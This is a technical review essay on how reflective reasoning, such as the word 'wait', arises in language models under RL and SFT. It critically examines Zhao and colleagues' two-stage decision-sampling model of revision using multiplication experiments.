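Zhu and colleagues then gave the base model the distilled model's reasoning, cut off just before the distilled model wrote "wait". The base model now reflected 18.6% of the time. They take this as a sign of a latent ability, and it may be one. But base models are trained to continue text in the style they are given, so the base model may have been imitating the inserted text, which came from a model that writes "wait" very often.

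Zhu and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at every layer. They compared the states at tokens just before a reflection, often a full stop, with those at similar tokens that no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The two groups separated clearly in both models. On its own this is weak evidence, because a model computes its next token from these states, so they have to differ somehow between places where "wait" is likely and places where it isn't.

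Changing the states is a stronger test. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the average state without reflection from the average state before reflection, which gives a direction $v$ at each layer. While the model was writing, they replaced the hidden state $h$ at one layer with

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle.$$

A positive $\alpha$ increases the size of the state's component along $v$, and a small negative $\alpha$ shrinks it. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

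| Model | Unchanged | Direction strengthened | Direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% (1,515) | 36.9% (1,836) | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 56.8% (2,671) | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% (1,613) | 57.7% (2,887) | Not reported |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.1% (4,755) | 87.4% (9,458) | 83.2% (3,716) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |

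The three models not trained on reasoning traces gained between 9 and 14 points. The distilled models gained at most 3.3 points, although their responses became at least twice as long. Weakening the direction shortened the distilled models' responses by 22% and 32% and lowered their scores by 0.9 and 1.5 points.

Length alone doesn't explain the gains. When Zhu and colleagues instead forced the models to continue by adding "wait" to the end of short responses, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 3,986 tokens but reached only 46.0%, and Llama fell to 40.1%. A direction they extracted from science questions also worked on mathematics.

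It is less clear that the direction makes models correct their mistakes, because the results give only final accuracy. Some of the gain might come from models finishing with a usable answer more often. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, the unchanged Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Strengthening the direction lowered that score to 14.8%.

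### The base model behind R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that model and several smaller base models on 500 MATH problems. Nearly all the models already reflected. In one response about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

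Liu, Chen and colleagues counted a response as reflective only if it was flagged by both a phrase list and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. They counted a problem as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses did. This generous rule explains how they could find a fair amount of reflection in a base model when DeepSeek found the word "wait" nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training.

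RL made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model. To test whether this reflection improved accuracy, Liu, Chen and colleagues chose problems on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these problems, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection may still have helped, since a model may be more likely to recheck its work after making a mistake.

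They also offer a more mundane explanation for the growth in response length that often accompanies reports of reflection. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens, so training favors longer wrong responses. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Lee and colleagues later used, removes this division. It stopped wrong responses from getting steadily longer.

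A base model's pretraining data may also include more than plain text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every question they were given without any special prompt format. Liu, Chen and colleagues call these models "SFT-like" and suspect that the pretraining data included questions followed by answers. If so, many zero-RL experiments compare RL after SFT with RL after something close to SFT.

### Whether RL needs the habit to be there first

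Even rare reflection in a base model could matter a great deal, because RL can only reward what the model samples. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of RL. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

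Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working from the target towards the given numbers

Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than the small Llama model did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them than the small one but still did little backtracking.

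Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues next changed Llama itself. They "primed" it with a little SFT on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen habits, then ran the same RL. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. Priming with empty reasoning or with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the benefit did not come from extra tokens. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

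This last result counts against the view that SFT on reflection fails because the examples are flawed. The primed model didn't need correct examples, because the reward in the RL stage could train it toward correct answers. In models primed with all four habits, RL increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining.

A change to pretraining had a similar effect. Gandhi and colleagues built two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, one rich in the four habits and one with very few of them. They used a Qwen model to rewrite both sets in the same question, thought and answer format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama matched Qwen's improvement under RL after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after the same amount of pretraining on the second.

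This suggests that SFT and RL can have different effects. SFT or pretraining supplied the habits, and RL made the ones that led to right answers more common. Cho and colleagues' small code model likewise needed SFT before SCoRe would work on it.

Countdown is a favourable case, though, since the obvious way to solve it is to try combinations and discard the ones that fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in ordinary mathematics. After RL, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.8% over five benchmarks, while a version with extra pretraining on mathematical text averaged 14.8%. The extra pretraining changed the model's mathematical knowledge as well as its habits, so the experiment can't show which raised the score.

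Qwen also changed how it checked its work. Midway through training, it wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked, without commenting on the failures. A count of reflective phrases would have fallen as the model became better at the task.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often 120 models with known or partly known training histories wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens, mostly on MATH500. They treated a rate below 0.05 as near absence. Earlier work, such as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had used a language model to judge reflective behaviour during zero-RL. Kou and colleagues counted a word instead, partly because one of the two judge models they tried got the direction of a trend wrong.

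| Model | Training stage | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8 → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9 → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2 → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on traces | 35.8 → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | SFT on traces | 82.0 → 93.0% | 0 → 1.56 |
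| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3 → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8 → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

They found 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that did not use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the group's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it either. Nearly all the sentence openers they counted were "however", which can introduce a correction but usually just marks a contrast.

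These models learned less reasoning than their accuracy gains suggest. Kou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9% before RL, but Liu, Chen and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model on the same benchmark by leaving out the prompt template. Much of the rise to 76.0% after RL probably came from the model learning to handle the prompt and to stop when it had finished. Even so, RL made the models much more useful without making them write "wait".

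The exception is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL recipe that other researchers had applied to Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The result held under other sampling settings. Qwen3-14B-Base stayed below the threshold after the same recipe, and so did Qwen3-4B-Base after Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run. They suspect that the habit was latent in Qwen3-4B-Base because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data.

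Qwen3-4B-Base may be less unusual than the count of one in 18 suggests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also saw "Wait" become much more common after zero-RL from the same base model. Their problems were harder and the base model already used the word occasionally in their tests, but zero-RL has now increased its use in this model under two different recipes.

Training data introduced the word "wait" far more reliably. In OLMo-3, the word was almost absent during pretraining and appeared during mid-training, when the developers included reasoning traces in the data. Of 14 models that started without the word and went through SFT on reasoning traces, 13 used it afterward. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, rarely wrote "wait" but, according to the published figure, opened sentences with "but" 98 times per 1,000 sampled tokens. The evidence shows at which training stage the word appeared but not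 which documents introduced it, and the stages differ in more than whether they include reasoning traces.

Base models that don't write "wait" are also becoming harder to find. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already write it about once or twice per 1,000 tokens. Anyone who runs zero-RL on such a model and sees "wait" in the output learns very little about where it came from.

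### What RL does to an inherited word

RL can make a model use "wait" more often if the base model already uses it. This happened in both released zero-RL recipes that started from such a base model, OLMo-3's and MiMo's. In the OLMo-3 run, the word peaked at 17 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and one solution used it 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

The form of the word also changed during RL. At the start, 89% of occurrences were "Wait," with a comma. By the end, only 38% were, repeated chains such as "Wait, wait" were nearly twice as frequent, and sentences beginning with the word had shrunk from about 12 words to 6. In a test with planted arithmetic errors, the word still appeared more often after an error than after a correct step, so its use had not become random.

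RL doesn't always produce this growth. When Kou and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base model, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times in the released run. RL after SFT changed the rate very little in OLMo-3's reasoning models.

RL can even eliminate the word "Wait". In a preregistered experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never used it in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

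Responses had also shrunk from 2,466 tokens to 767, so RL might only have removed padding. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, which created strong pressure to shorten them. But the word still disappeared from finished responses when the limit was much higher.

In the Countdown experiment, by contrast, RL strengthened the backtracking that SFT had put in. The difference probably comes from the examples. Claude's Countdown solutions gave up on failing approaches, while the "Wait," in the 512 traces only began sentences. If the word doesn't improve the answer, RL doesn't reward keeping it. When the traces contained a neutral opener, "Next,", instead, it also fell to about an eighth of its earlier rate. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody has fine-tuned copies of the same model on useful and useless reflection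 and compared what remains after RL.

These results cover only the use of the word "wait", and Kou and colleagues claim no more than that. A model can reconsider without writing it. DeepSeek-R1 often signals reconsideration with "alternatively", according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), and Qwen on Countdown ended up using no words for it. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, yet its checkpoints could recover from errors when Essential AI supplied the word. The 17 runs without "wait" may therefore contain silent checking, or their gains may come almost entirely from better first answers, as Kang and colleagues would predict.

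### Zero-RL with a trillion parameters

The largest model in those 18 runs had 32 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to the trillion-parameter Ling-2.5-1T-Base and report that self-verification emerged spontaneously, with a reward based only on the correct answer and the required format. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family had needed a hand-designed reward to verify its work. If scale explains the difference, experiments on small models could have failed to show what RL can create.

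The published evidence for self-verification is a single worked example. The model calculates the volume of liquid in a partly filled cylindrical tank, checks the result against a known formula, writes "Wait", rechecks an integral and finds that all its methods agree. This reflection confirms the answer, as did most of those that Kang and colleagues examined. Tang and colleagues do not say how often the model verified its work or how often this changed an answer.

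Tang and colleagues have more evidence that RL extended what the model could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. But by discovery they mean unlocking abilities that were dormant after pretraining, and they state that pretraining sets a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. The model also wrote remarks like "brain fart" when it noticed an error, which they trace to internet forums in the pretraining data. The word "wait" could easily have the same source.

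SFT also did well in the same project. On AIME 2024, the 104-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% after its own zero-RL and 86.2% after SFT on traces from an RL-trained expert. For the trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct traces from the first RL stage, removed repeated checks and other redundant text, and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest. Its score rose from 89.1% to 92.3%. SFT efficiently transferred reasoning that had developed through RL, with fewer checks than before.

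Tang and colleagues don't report how often Ling-2.5-1T-Base reflects before RL, so their result fits two explanations equally well. RL may have created reflection at this scale, or it may have made reflection learned from the training data more frequent, as it did in OLMo-3.

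## The model that splits reflection into sampling and deciding

A language model may fail to correct a wrong answer because it doesn't notice the error, or because it notices, tries again and fails again. In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed the Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis, which separates these two failures by treating reflection as a loop in which the model produces an answer, then keeps it or tries again. They argue that RL's advantage over SFT lies mainly in the choice between keeping and retrying. Their account of reflection is simple enough to check that claim with a little arithmetic, and the claim doesn't hold on the hardest problems in their experiment.

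### One network with two jobs

Given a problem $Q$, the model works in rounds. In round $k$ it writes some reasoning $T_k$ and a candidate answer $A_k$. It then either stops, which makes $A_k$ final, or resamples, which starts another round. The state after round $k$ is

$$s_k = (Q, A_k, T_k),$$

meaning the problem together with the current answer and the reasoning behind it. The sampling policy $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ gives the probability of each possible piece of reasoning and answer. The decision policy $\pi_d$ gives the probability of stopping or resampling.

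Both policies are the same network, which still predicts one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues call the split analytical and don't claim that any particular part of the network handles decisions. They took the idea from the options framework, an older RL theory in which an agent commits to an extended action, such as walking to a door, and a separate rule determines when that action ends. Here the extended action is a whole attempt at the problem.

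The invented trace for 17 × 24 has two rounds. The model samples 398, resamples, samples 408 and stops, and the probability of that sequence is the product of the four steps. For a response with $K$ rounds,

$$P(\tau \mid Q) = \left[\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{\text{sample}}(A_k, T_k \mid s_{k-1})\right]\left[\prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \pi_d(\text{resample} \mid s_k)\right]\pi_d(\text{stop} \mid s_K).$$

The logarithm of this product is a sum, with one set of terms for sampling and another for deciding. Zhao and colleagues start their argument about gradients from that separation. The reward is 1 if the last answer is right and 0 otherwise, however many rounds it took.

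S²R, SPOC and PAG also separate solving from judging, but they train the model to write explicit verdicts. Zhao and colleagues want to explain models like DeepSeek-R1, which were not trained to write verdicts in a fixed format. An observer has to infer these models' decisions from what they do next.

### From three probabilities to an accuracy

To compare trained models, Zhao and colleagues reduce the two policies to three numbers:

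- $p_s$, the probability that a sampled answer is right
- $p_{d|C}$, the probability that the model stops when its answer is right
- $p_{d|W}$, the probability that it resamples when its answer is wrong

A model that always accepts its first answer has $p_{d|C} = 1$ and $p_{d|W} = 0$, and one that never accepts an answer has the reverse. A model with good judgement has high values for both.

A round can end in three ways. The model accepts a right answer with probability $p_s\,p_{d|C}$ and accepts a wrong one with probability $(1-p_s)(1-p_{d|W})$. Otherwise it resamples, either because it rejected a right answer or because it rejected a wrong one, with probability

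$$r = p_s(1-p_{d|C}) + (1-p_s)\,p_{d|W}.$$

To finish with a right answer in round $n$, the model must resample $n-1$ times and then accept a right answer, which has probability $r^{n-1}p_s\,p_{d|C}$. Adding this up over all rounds gives a geometric series:

$$\text{Accuracy} = p_s\,p_{d|C}\,(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots) = \frac{p_s\,p_{d|C}}{1 - \left[p_s(1-p_{d|C}) + (1-p_s)\,p_{d|W}\right]}.$$

If a model gets a fifth of its samples right, keeps 98% of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones, it accepts a right answer in the first round 19.6% of the time and resamples 40.4% of the time. The second round adds 7.9 percentage points to its accuracy, the third 3.2 and the fourth 1.3, and with more rounds accuracy approaches 33%. If the same model never rejected a wrong answer, it would rarely resample, and its accuracy would be about 20%.

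The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. The odds of finishing right are the ratio of accepted right answers to accepted wrong ones:

$$\frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1-\text{Accuracy}} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s}\times\frac{p_{d|C}}{1-p_{d|W}}.$$

The first factor depends only on sampling and the second only on deciding. Rejecting half of the wrong answers doubles the odds, however hard the problem is. Doubling the odds raises accuracy a lot when the model is right about half the time, but very little when it is right one time in a hundred. The equation also shows that retries help only if $p_{d|C} + p_{d|W}$ exceeds 1. If a model resamples right and wrong answers equally often, the sum is exactly 1 and retries don't improve its accuracy.

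Strong judgement can make up for weak sampling unless $p_s$ is zero, but large gains are demanding. To get from 20% to 90% accuracy, the model in the example would have to reject about 97% of its wrong answers and make between four and five attempts per problem on average.

Fix and break rates follow from the same quantities. After a rejection the process starts afresh, so the probability that a wrong first answer leads to a right final one is $p_{d|W}$ times the final accuracy, or 16% in the example. The break rate is $(1 - p_{d|C})$ times the probability of finishing wrong, or 1.3%. A low fix rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at spotting errors. In these terms, the PAG model, which flagged most of its errors but corrected few, had a high $p_{d|W}$ and a low $p_s$ on the problems it had already failed.

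### The multiplication experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on multiplication. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave it problems in the form "Calculate 123 * 4567. Think step by step", and marked a response correct only if its final number exactly matched the answer.

The study compared two versions of SFT with RL. One version of SFT used worked solutions that led straight to the answer. The other used reflective traces, which could include several attempts, a remark that something had gone wrong and a correction. Each SFT dataset had 20,000 examples, and the model trained on it for four passes. The RL model trained with GRPO for two passes, with eight responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

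The test sets had 100 problems for each size from 3×3, a three-digit number times another three-digit number, up to 3×9.

| Problem size | Before training | SFT, no reflection | SFT, reflective traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 74% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| 3×4 | 34% | 32% | 92% | 91% |
| 3×5 | 5% | 6% | 94% | 92% |
| 3×6 | 1% | 2% | 49% | 90% |
| 3×7 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 72% |
| 3×8 | 3% | 0% | 1% | 53% |
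| 3×9 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 34% |

Up to 3×5, the RL model and the SFT model trained on reflective traces perform indistinguishably. Over the next two sizes, the SFT model's accuracy drops from 94% to 49% and then to 4%, while the RL model's declines gradually. With 100 problems per size, the 95% confidence intervals at 3×6 are about 39% to 59% for SFT and 84% to 96% for RL, so chance in the choice of problems can't explain the difference.

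The paper is inconsistent about which problem sizes the models trained on. Its main text treats 3×3 and 3×4 as the training distribution, but its appendix says the training set was split equally between 4×5 and 5×4 problems. The appendix is more specific and fits the scores better, since the SFT model's accuracy stays high through 3×5 and falls sharply once one factor has six digits. If the appendix is right, none of the test sizes appeared in training.

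The SFT model collapsed on 3×6 problems, even though they need slightly less arithmetic than the 4×5 problems it had learned. Long multiplication takes 18 single-digit products for a 3×6 problem and 20 for a 4×5 problem, and neither answer can have more than nine digits. The difference was that the longer number had an unfamiliar length. The model seems to have learned a procedure tied to familiar lengths, which would make its samples worse whether or not it also became worse at judging them.

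The SFT baseline without reflection is puzzling because training on 20,000 worked multiplications left the model's scores within three points of their starting values at every size. Perhaps the steps in those solutions were too large for the model to carry out reliably. If so, the reflective traces may have helped because they spelled out more of the arithmetic, and reflection alone can't explain the difference between the two SFT models. Zhao and colleagues refer readers to a replication repository for how they generated the traces.

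### The fitted probabilities

Zhao and colleagues estimated $p_s$ from the accuracy of first answers, and the other two numbers from how often each model stopped or tried again after a right answer and after a wrong one. They plotted the results by problem size and described them in words as ranges.

| | RL | SFT on reflective traces |
|---|---|---|
| $p_s$, a sample is right | About 80% on the easiest sizes, below 20% on the hardest | Similar on familiar sizes, then falls faster |
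| $p_{d\mid C}$, a right answer is kept | Near 100% throughout | High throughout |
| $p_{d\mid W}$, a wrong answer is rejected | 40% to 60%, even on the hardest sizes | Falls towards zero on unfamiliar sizes |

The formula predicts the RL model's accuracy closely at every size, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for the two-stage account. The RL model still rejects about half of its wrong answers at sizes where the SFT model accepts nearly all of its own, so they conclude that RL generalises better "primarily" because it produces a better decision policy.

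The difference in rejection rates is the paper's most valuable finding. It comes from a direct comparison of how two trained versions of one model handle their own wrong answers, and the RL version does clearly better. Kumar and colleagues had found a much smaller difference in fix rates between SCoRe and Pair-SFT.

Some of the fitted values are less reliable than others. The SFT model finished with one right answer on 3×8 problems and none on 3×9 problems, so there was almost no data for estimating how often it keeps a right answer. On 3×3 problems, the RL model's first answer was wrong only about 20 times in 100, so its estimated rejection rate has a standard error of several percentage points.

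A good match between predicted and observed accuracy is also weak evidence for the formula if a model nearly always stops after its first answer. Its final accuracy is then about the same as its first-answer accuracy, so the formula is almost certain to predict it well. For the RL model, the match does test one assumption, that later attempts succeed about as often as first ones.

### How much of the gap comes from deciding

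We can measure how much decisions contributed to the 34-point gap at 3×9 by giving one model the other's probabilities and recomputing the accuracy. This check is needed because a better decision policy there could still account for little of the gap.

For RL, $p_s = 0.2$, $p_{d|C} = 0.98$ and $p_{d|W} = 0.5$ fit the published ranges and predict a final accuracy of 33%, close to the observed 34%. For SFT, a rejection rate of zero means that $p_s$ is about the same as final accuracy. The SFT model got none of 100 problems right. The paper's confidence interval of 0% to 0% is an artefact of its approximation, which always gives zero width when no answers are correct. An exact calculation allows a true accuracy of up to about 3.6%, and the table assumes 1%.

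| Sampling from | Deciding from | Predicted accuracy at 3×9 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 1% |
| SFT | RL | 2% |
| RL | SFT | 20% |
| RL | RL | 33% |

Giving the SFT model RL's sampling raises its accuracy by about 19 points, while giving it RL's decisions raises it by only about one. Even if the SFT model's true $p_s$ were 3.6%, RL's decisions would raise its accuracy only to 7%. Better decisions help more once the samples are good enough, raising accuracy from 20% to 33%, but most of the gap at this size comes from sampling.

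The same is true at 3×7, where SFT scored 4% and RL 72%. If the SFT model rejected 60% of its wrong answers, the top of the range for RL, its odds of being correct would rise by a factor of 2.5 and its accuracy would rise to about 9%. To reach 72% by judgement alone, it would have to reject about 98% of its wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues' claim is most likely to hold at 3×6, where SFT scored 49% and RL 90%. If the SFT model rejected 60% of its wrong answers, it would reach about 71%, which covers roughly half of the gap. But the RL model's rejection rate may have been higher than 60% on easier problems. On 3×3 problems, its first answers were right 80% of the time and its final accuracy was 98%, which implies a rejection rate of about 92%. If the rate at 3×6 were 84%, better decisions would take the SFT model to 86% and account for nearly all of the gap. The ranges given in the text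 are too wide to determine how much of the gap better decisions explain.

So the importance of deciding relative to sampling probably changes with difficulty. Deciding could account for most of RL's advantage on problems that the SFT model still solves about half the time, but it can't on problem sizes where the SFT model almost never produces a right answer. RL's generalisation looks most impressive at those sizes.

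The paper's introduction fits this better than its abstract does. Zhao and colleagues report there that sampling is the main limit on performance outside the training distribution. They mean the decline within one model as problems get harder, not the gap between two models. But the RL model's own decline also comes from sampling, since it kept rejecting wrong answers at a fair rate while the share of right samples fell from about 80% to under 20%.

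These swaps are calculations with fitted numbers, so they depend on the model's assumptions. A direct experiment would let the RL-trained network accept or reject answers written by the SFT-trained one, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues didn't run it. The earlier study of a gate on a frozen model's steps came closer, but its models already produced plenty of good steps to choose from.

### Retries are not independent

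The accuracy formula uses the same $p_s$ for every attempt, an assumption Zhao and colleagues introduce when they fit the model. The general theory doesn't require it, because there the sampling policy can depend on the previous answer and reasoning.

Real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, partly because some problems are harder than others. Suppose that half of the problems have a $p_s$ of 40% and the other half have a $p_s$ of zero, so the average is still 20%. With the same decision policy as before, the model would get 57% of the first half right and none of the second, or 28% overall, whereas the formula predicts 33%. Retries can't help with the impossible problems, which make up a growing share of the remaining problems after the first round. Multiplication problems of a fixed size are unusually uniform in difficulty, which may be why the formula fits so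 well. A set of competition problems would be a much harder test of the formula.

The model writes its second attempt with the first in context, so it may copy its earlier mistake, or it may keep the correct steps and redo only the faulty one. In the 17 × 24 trace, for example, it changes 58 to 68 and keeps 340. "Resample" is a poor word for this kind of local repair, which is often easier than solving the problem from scratch.

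The formula has no penalty for extra attempts, but each response in the experiment had to fit within 8,192 tokens. A model that rejects too many answers will run out of tokens before it accepts one. Zhao and colleagues excluded responses that exceeded the limit when fitting the formula, but included them in the accuracy results. The fitted formula therefore doesn't account for one way a strict decision policy can fail.

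### Finding decisions by their wording

A trace has no labels for its decisions, so Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'll go back and check", "Let me recompute" and "I made a mistake". They counted a resample when such a phrase led to a new attempt.

The SFT model was trained on traces full of explicit error detection, but the RL model could develop its own habits, which need not include the listed phrases. Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model learned to drop failed combinations on Countdown without comment, and a phrase search would have missed all of those decisions. If the RL model did something similar, its true rejection rate was higher than the fitted one. Part of the SFT model's apparent collapse also comes from the measurement if that model sometimes revised silently on long problems. Zhao and colleagues don't report checking the phrase search against human readers.

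It is also unclear where deciding ends and sampling begins. The formal model treats a decision as a single choice between two options, but the measurements also count the text from the phrase to the next candidate answer as part of the decision. That text often contains new calculation, since a network usually finds that 17 × 4 is not 58 by multiplying again. A network that multiplies more reliably will therefore catch more of its own errors, so RL could raise $p_{d|W}$ by improving arithmetic, without teaching anything specific about when to reject an answer.

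The reasoning models in Kang and colleagues' study routinely rechecked right answers. If a recheck that ends in the same product counts as a new attempt, a $p_{d|C}$ near 100% means that the multiplication model hardly ever rechecked a right answer, which would make it quite unlike the models whose behaviour the hypothesis is supposed to explain. If it doesn't count, then a recheck that repeats a wrong product doesn't count as a rejection either, and $p_{d|W}$ measures how often the model moved to a different product, whether or not it expressed doubt about the first.

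### Unequal training and a narrow test

If RL used the same 20,000 problems as SFT, its two passes with eight responses per problem produced 320,000 responses, while SFT went through 20,000 fixed traces four times. RL also used on-policy data and penalized bad responses, so the experiment compares two whole training recipes. It doesn't include SFT on the model's own successful retries, as in Kumar and colleagues' STaR baseline, or SFT with a comparable number of samples.

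Zhao and colleagues used one task and one starting model, and their confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test problems. In another training run, the SFT model might have collapsed at a different problem size. Multiplication is a useful test because researchers can raise the difficulty one digit at a time and the right answer is never in dispute. But a model has few ways to check an exact product other than recalculating it, whereas a logic puzzle gives it more to check an answer against. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the two policies in other domains is still difficult. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper, an extension of it or an independent replication.

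For evidence beyond multiplication, they rely on other groups' work, and they use it selectively. They cite Kang and colleagues' finding that fix rates stay flat after SFT, and they say that repeating the first answer seems universal in models trained this way. They don't mention that Kang and colleagues found a similar result for RL.

Even the SFT result is weaker support than it seems. That fix rate is computed over pairs of successive answers, so it counts only wrong answers that were followed by another answer. This makes it close to the success rate of a retry, which the hypothesis assigns to sampling. It is evidence about decisions only if repeating a wrong answer counts as choosing to keep it. Zhao and colleagues reasonably interpret the echoes that way, but a model that actually rechecked and made the same mistake again would also repeat its answer.

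## The argument that rewards and imitation train the decision to revise differently

The fitted probabilities show that the two models differ in how often they reject wrong answers, but not why. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. They argue that a reward trains answers and decisions evenly, whereas SFT works like a KL penalty, which acts mainly on long answers and leaves short decisions poorly trained. They are right about the reward. But by the same reasoning, SFT trains both just as evenly, and the KL penalty in their experiment was probably too weak to matter.

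### Balanced and unbalanced gradients

In the stop-or-resample model, the log-probability of a response is a sum of terms for answers and terms for decisions, so the policy gradient also has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k Q_{\text{sample}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{sample}}(A_k, T_k \mid s_{k-1}) + \sum_k Q_d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_d(a_k \mid s_k)\right],$$

where $a_k$ is the decision to stop or resample after answer $A_k$. A Q-value is the total reward to expect from an action onwards, and here it sets how strongly training pushes that action up or down.

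Zhao and colleagues call the way a reward feeds into these two coefficients its gradient attribution. Attribution is balanced if both Q-values depend on the future through the same quantity and have comparable sizes. It is unbalanced if the immediate reward for an answer exceeds the immediate reward for a decision by more than a constant factor, for instance because the answer's reward grows with its length. They argue that one network can't learn both to answer and to decide well from unbalanced signals, because updates meant for one task interfere with the other, but they don't measure this interference directly.

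### One advantage for the whole response

Their Theorem 3.1 covers the reward. GRPO gives a whole response one advantage $A$, so for any answer and the decision after it,

$$Q_{\text{sample}} = Q_d = \gamma^{\ell} A,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of answer tokens from that round to the end and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. GRPO doesn't discount, so both values are simply $A$.

This describes GRPO accurately, but the balance is limited. An answer of 200 tokens still contributes 200 terms to the gradient, while a one-token decision contributes one. Zhao and colleagues count those tokens when they analyse the KL penalty but not the reward. If the number of terms determines what a network learns, the reward favours answers too.

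A shared coefficient also gives equal credit to a good decision and a bad answer in the same response. Zhao and colleagues criticise SFT for raising the likelihood of a whole trace without separating the choice to retry from the quality of the answer. GRPO doesn't separate them within a response either, and can do so only by comparing many responses.

### A penalty that adds up over tokens

Theorem 3.2 covers the KL penalty, which Zhao and colleagues subtract from the reward as a sum of log-ratios over all tokens. An answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ and a one-token decision $a$ contribute

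$$d^{\text{sample}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid \cdot)}, \qquad d^{\text{decision}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \cdot)}.$$

If a typical log-ratio has size $\delta$, an answer of $L$ tokens adds about $L\delta$ to the penalty, and the decision adds about $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues give the length of a typical attempt as 100 to 500 tokens, so the penalty would keep answers close to the reference model but let the reward change decisions more freely.

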